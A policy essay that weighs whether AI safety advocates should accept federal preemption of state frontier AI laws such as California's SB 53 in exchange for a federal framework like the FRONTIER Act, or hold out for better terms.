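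Leicht thought Ball was offering too little, because advocates who saw little danger of losing SB 53 would have to risk their alliances with the child safety and labor groups whose laws Congress would override. He wanted advocates to get a stronger bill and, in return, to keep their demands narrow and leave out rules on AI's present harms.

He was right that a federal copy of SB 53 would not be enough. The bills that Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June and July both offered more than that, and many safety groups still did not think they offered enough.

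Bullock wanted narrower preemption than either Ball or Leicht. Under his one-to-one principle, Congress would override a category of state law only after choosing a federal policy to replace it or deliberately leaving the subject unregulated. He based this on how Americans had divided authority over earlier technologies. When electric light was new, for example, nobody could have sensibly drawn the boundaries between city, state and federal authority over electricity. In the 1880s, power stations could serve only customers within a few miles, so cities regulated them. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate sales in 1935, after long-distance transmission had become practical.

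He therefore also wanted preemption to be short. He thought even Ball's three years might be too long, since OpenAI had not released ChatGPT three years before he was writing. He suggested that two years might work for narrow categories of law.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption was a fairly good test of Bullock's prediction that most of the AI safety community would support or accept a one-to-one trade.

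The public response was less favorable than he had expected. The 20 organizations that wrote to Senate leaders in September still wanted a federal floor, which would rule out even one-to-one preemption of stronger state laws.

The test was imperfect because Bullock had assumed strong federal rules, and the July bill had gaps that he might not have accepted either. Some of the organizations might also have accepted less in private than they asked for in public. Still, after their letter, it is hard to assume that narrow preemption alone would win over most safety groups. Sponsors who wanted their support would probably also have had to put the federal rules into effect before the state laws lapsed, and perhaps give the preemption an end date.

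## The case for holding out

Safety advocates who hold out reject federal bills that offer poor terms for limiting the states, and rely on state laws while they wait for a better offer. In 2025, Leicht urged them to settle. In June 2026, he set out the argument for waiting, which is that advocates could tolerate having no deal because the state laws stayed in force, and that Congress's offers had improved as time passed and states enacted more laws. Against this, he argued that waiting loses time and that other political interests would arrive.

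Some advocates also have reasons to refuse a deal that don't depend on getting a better offer. States might never recover the authority they lost, and a federal copy of SB 53 wouldn't make up for the loss.

### Living with the state laws

Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports both state and federal safety laws, accepts that advocates have a decent fallback. In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), he writes that states that have acted are increasingly setting a de facto national standard. But he wants Congress to act immediately. He thinks lawmakers are wasting political capital on preemption, which he calls a losing issue among voters, and should judge a federal bill by whether it improves oversight.

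His advice would get advocates a federal law without concessions, but only if enough Republicans will vote for a bill that doesn't preempt state laws. As of August, the only Republicans who had sponsored a serious frontier bill with audits had done so in exchange for preemption.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, also calls the cost of complying with the state laws a "rounding error" for leading developers. He writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that nobody has produced systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. If he is right, companies have little reason to fight hard against the present laws, which makes the fallback more secure, but they also have little reason to make concessions to get rid of them.

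Bullock also objects to holding out, because he expects that without a new federal law, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will deal with serious risks case by case, in an increasingly secretive and legally doubtful way. Advocates who reject a bill would then get the state laws plus whatever the White House improvises. In July he concluded that doing nothing indefinitely was "no longer a defensible course of action."

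Improvised federal action sometimes gives advocates what they want, such as the White House's December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors. But a president can drop such a policy as easily as he adopted it. In *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy illustrates the danger with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up without a statute in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telecom companies. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress established by law, has survived for about sixty years.

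The federal testing center, CAISI, is in a similar position because the commerce secretary created it and Congress has not written it into law. Holding out protects state laws that Congress might otherwise override, but it leaves the main federal body for testing frontier models dependent on officials who could close it.

### Better offers and lost time

The progress from a bare moratorium to bills with audits and emergency powers is the best evidence for waiting. Leicht's own reaction supports it. He called the July FRONTIER Act a good bill and "actually worth going for" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable comments that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office released within a week of the bill. In the same collection, Bullock, who weeks earlier had judged the June draft worse than no law, called the July bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction. Groups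 that refused the draft had waited seven weeks for a bill that both men preferred.

However, the July bill was worse in some respects, since it made preemption permanent and dropped whistleblower protections. The next offer may also not be better than the last. Anthropic's Mythos model and the midterm elections explain some of the improvement so far, and advocates cannot count on similar events in 2027.

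A better bill is also worth little if it doesn't pass. Bullock thought even the July bill would be a "pretty heavy lift." In June, Trahan told reporters that she would not have started the effort unless she believed something needed to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Six months later, neither of the bills she wrote with Obernolte had reached the House floor.

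The invented scale from the earlier bargaining example can show how much lost time matters. Suppose the state laws are worth 4 to advocates, and a bill worth 6 will certainly pass if they support it. They could instead wait two years for a bill worth 10, which may never pass. The first bill would gain them 2 and the second would gain them 6, so if the delay didn't matter, they should wait whenever the second bill has more than a one-in-three chance of passing.

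Suppose that a law's benefits build up evenly over the period in which it can make a difference. If that period is ten years, a two-year delay loses a fifth of the gain, and the later bill needs at least a 42% chance of passing to be worth waiting for. If the period is four years, the delay loses half the gain, and the bill needs at least a 67% chance. If it is two years, the delay loses all of the gain, so no later bill is worth waiting for.

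| Years in which a law can make a difference | Gain from the later bill after a two-year delay | Chance of passing needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No cost of delay | 6 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 4 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | Waiting is never worthwhile |

People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have the strongest reason to settle, although they are often the ones who most want strict rules. Bullock's estimate that AI could have extremely serious consequences within two to ten years covers the whole range in the table.

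Leicht's second reply is that AI safety advocates don't control the states' authority, so another group could agree to preemption first in exchange for something else. IAPP reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a package that would combine preemption with children's online safety rules. Such a package could override state AI laws and give AI safety advocates nothing, because the concessions would go to child-safety groups.

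Blackburn is an uncertain partner for the White House because she negotiated a shorter moratorium in 2025 and then abandoned it on the Senate floor. After January, any such package would also need many Democratic votes. But Democrats too could neglect frontier risk in favor of more popular causes, as Leicht warned in 2025.

The new interests also make preemption harder to pass. In June more than 200 state lawmakers from both parties and 42 states signed a letter urging Congress to oppose any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). By August, more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to Knapp.

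The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, also released surveys from the sponsors' districts. It found that 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk," and that 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening local laws, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. The surveys probably overstate opposition, because people are more likely to oppose a bill when the question describes it as weakening safety laws.

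Other interests therefore seem more likely to crowd out a federal frontier law than to eliminate the state ones. That is a serious drawback for someone who thinks only a federal agency can handle the worst risks, but a minor one for someone who mainly wants to keep SB 53.

### Whether states could recover their authority

Advocates can reject a bill this year and support a similar one next year, but they cannot easily undo a law that strips states of power. Bullock worried that the June draft would lock in a good but inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, even if more capable models later required stricter rules. He also points out that state frontier laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. Three states enacted frontier laws in the ten months after September 2025, while Congress enacted none. Weinberg adds that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet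 began.

The June draft's three-year limit on preemption was meant to address this concern. A preempted state law usually stays on the books, and the state can enforce it again once the federal bar ends. The Supreme Court took this view in *In re Rahrer* (1891), when it held that Kansas did not have to reenact its alcohol ban after Congress removed an obstacle to enforcing it against imported liquor. California could probably have resumed enforcing SB 53 on the day the bar expired, unless it had repealed the law in the meantime.

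But if Congress had enacted the draft at the end of 2026, the bar would have lasted until the end of 2029, and state law would have been out of date by then. California would have had a statute written for the models of 2025. New York's new office would have had little to do. Illinois developers would not have undergone any audits under the state's law, because the audit requirement starts in 2028.

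Legislatures could probably update the laws quickly if they still wanted to. The California and Illinois bills passed their state senates by wide margins, and California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. But the people who wrote the first laws might have left state government by then. Bores and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, both ran for Congress in 2026, and Newsom leaves office in January. Companies would also have spent three years following a single federal rule, and could argue that states were about to disrupt a system that worked.

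It is harder to predict whether Congress would extend the bar. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. An industry used to freedom from state rules has a strong reason to lobby for an extension, and party leaders can attach one to a must-pass bill.

A different law shows that renewal is not automatic. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Roll Call reported in June that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency had helped hold up the act's long-term renewal. A bar on state AI laws would have more determined opponents than either of these laws.

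An expiry date would at least make deadlock favor the states again, because supporters of preemption would need a new majority, and probably 60 senators, to keep it. That is much better for advocates than the July bill's permanent preemption, which would last until someone assembled the votes to repeal it.

The July bill also had a drafting flaw that could have made a permanent loss worse. Parshall noticed that nothing tied its preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the bill's disclosure rules under the First Amendment, the bar on state disclosure laws could have survived. The same ruling would probably have doomed SB 53 too, but with the bar still in place, states could not have tried a narrower disclosure law that a court might accept. Parshall thought one added sentence could fix this, and advocates willing to deal could reasonably have insisted on it.

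Permanent preemption is less dangerous when it is narrow. The July bill's preemption did not cover limits on releasing dangerous models, so New York could probably have restored the ban it had dropped. The fear of losing state authority forever is therefore a strong reason to refuse broad preemption but a weaker reason to refuse one-to-one preemption, which Bullock calls "a very reasonable compromise."

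### SB 53 as the price

Two months after Newsom signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a memo called *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI welcomed the law as a first step for transparency but identified four things Congress would have to add.

SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. ARI expected California to learn of violations from the press and whistleblowers, and to act only in fairly egregious cases. The law also sets no minimum standard for those promises, so a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would not have to reduce it.

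ARI's other two concerns were about turning a state law into a federal one. California can amend SB 53 fairly easily, but Congress can take years to change a statute even when most members agree. ARI therefore wanted an agency with the power to change which models, developers and incidents a federal law covered. It also wanted federal experts to have authority to act when a catastrophe was imminent.

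The memo presented New York's RAISE Act as a better template because it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Once New York dropped that ban, ARI's criticism of SB 53 applied to New York's law too. Advocates could no longer tell Congress that a large state had adopted a stricter standard and that developers were operating under it. A senator who wanted only transparency could point to two large states that had chosen the same approach.

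Later laws and bills supplied some of what ARI had asked for.

| What ARI found missing from SB 53 | New York (amended) | Illinois | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on compliance | None | Yearly audit | Licensed assessment every six months | Yearly audit, plus licensed assessment of the very largest developers |
| A minimum level of safety | None | None | Assessors judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with unclear consequences | Assessors judge safeguards, but only at the very largest developers |
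| An agency that can update the rules | General power to implement the act | No explicit power | Commerce could update key definitions | Commerce could raise the size thresholds but not lower them |
| Emergency powers | None | None | None | Commerce could suspend a model |

States have done the least to set a minimum level of safety, which is where New York's original bill was strongest. The federal drafts only partly addressed it. If New York had kept its ban, advocates would have had a statute to copy on the point where Congress was most hesitant.

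A modest state law can limit how much a federal law requires. Drafters start from existing text, and much of the June draft's disclosure section came from California's SB 53. Sponsors then have to defend each addition separately, while companies can accept the rest because they already follow it. Audits were the main part of the draft's frontier rules that went beyond SB 53. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and warned that it could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner.

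Illinois may have had a similar effect in July, when the sponsors replaced licensed assessments with an Illinois-style audit for all but the very largest developers. The timing is consistent with a weaker state rule leading them to weaken the federal one. But they may simply have doubted that there would be enough licensed assessors.

The state laws did not limit every federal demand. The July bill gave an official the power to suspend a model, although no state had done so. State laws seem to restrain Congress most on subjects they already regulate, where companies have a milder version to prefer.

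When advocates praise a state law, they can also make it harder to ask for more. Wiener told a Washington conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A company that wanted Congress to copy SB 53 and go no further could quote Wiener, who wrote the law.

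Wiener probably did not mean that states should stop there. He called it absurd for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, and he predicted that requirements for outside audits could return under California's next governor. A federal SB 53 would extend the law's whistleblower protections and reporting duties nationwide. California could still require audits if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. ARI's memo and Wiener's remark conflict only if Congress bars states from going further, which is what a company would want in return for supporting the bill.

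### Who objected to the June draft, and why

Nearly every advocacy group that commented on the Great American AI Act opposed its preemption clause, and only some would have accepted a better version.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, objected to preemption in principle. She said it made the bill "illegitimate as a democratic matter," because people should be able to respond to a major new technology in real time. Weinberg wanted zero years of preemption and a federal floor on risks such as national security. He thought several legislatures working in parallel would find solutions that a single regulator would miss, so he saw no reason to stop the states even if Congress were very capable.

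Other groups distrusted Congress or had different laws to protect. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) rejected the idea that lawmakers who had failed to protect children's safety and consumers' data would add AI safeguards later. The ACLU warned that the draft could block privacy and antidiscrimination rules as well as AI safety laws. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no." On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter."

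Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return." That was close to true for the groups that had worked for those laws, but not for frontier safety, where the draft offered audits and a much larger federal testing center. Better frontier rules would not have satisfied Haworth, because they would not have helped the groups that stood to lose their state laws.

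The Alliance for Secure AI's position was more negotiable. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," which the June draft did not do. He supported the draft's licensed assessors, but he also told the Washington Examiner that states should continue to lead, so it is unclear how much federal protection would have satisfied him.

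MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Encode had joined ARI, Public Citizen and other groups in collecting thousands of petitions against preemption from Massachusetts voters. Yet in July Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the FRONTIER Act "meaningfully better" and a step in the right direction, although it would still have preempted the main state frontier laws. Knapp called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits of AI companies, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. In August the digital rights group Public Knowledge backed the bill, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

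ARI's position is the hardest to classify. Its president, Brad Carson, complained in June that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, an objection to any preemption of stricter state laws. In July the group acknowledged that the new bill was an improvement and listed the changes it wanted. In September, ARI and Encode signed the letter that called for a federal floor.

These reactions suggest that some groups would settle for less than they demanded in June. They do not show that any particular group would have backed the July bill as written. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, and Calvin said that important issues remained. Groups can also praise a bill to encourage its sponsors to keep improving it. Still, a Democratic senator who wanted to vote for narrow preemption could have cited several respected safety experts, which would have been difficult in June. Holding out becomes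 harder as the offer gets better, because each improvement gives some coalition members a reason to leave.

### Signs that waiting has gone on too long

Advocates who hold out will never have a reason to settle if they treat every better offer as proof that waiting works and every worse one as too poor to accept. To avoid this, they would need to decide in advance what would change their minds.

The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide some evidence of whether holding out can win better federal terms. Massachusetts lawmakers have until January 5 to pass their frontier provisions, and most other states hold their main sessions in the first half of the year. If no state has added a frontier law by the summer, companies will have less reason to fear new ones. Advocates who were counting on further state laws to improve the federal terms should then expect worse offers.

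Advocates would learn more from new Republican sponsors in Congress than from stronger bill text. Representative Celeste Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the December bills, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Democrats reintroduce these bills in January and several Republican senators join them, the decision to wait will look wise. If months pass and Republicans support only bills with preemption, a strong federal law without that trade is probably unavailable until at least 2029. Advocates should then compare the July bill with two more years of state laws instead of with the SAFE AI Act.

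Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, which brings the deadline for passing it closer. The early end of Bullock's range is two years from July 2026, or July 2028. For the act's main provisions to be in force by then, Congress would have to pass it by January 2027, which is now almost impossible. Anyone who takes the shortest forecasts seriously should care less about how strict a bill eventually becomes and more about which powers take effect immediately.

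The clearest sign that holding out was a mistake would be a serious accident that a rejected bill would probably have prevented. The Hugging Face breach doesn't qualify, because it happened in July, only weeks after the June draft appeared and too soon for any version of the bill to be in force. An accident in 2028 would be harder to excuse, because a bill could have been in force by then.

Advocates could also wait too long if the state laws fail while they hold out. A court might block SB 53, or California might agree not to enforce it in exchange for federal money. Either would make the laws worth much less in a trade, so advocates would have to settle before it happened, when they could only guess whether it would. Colorado's law was paused suddenly, so they might get little warning.
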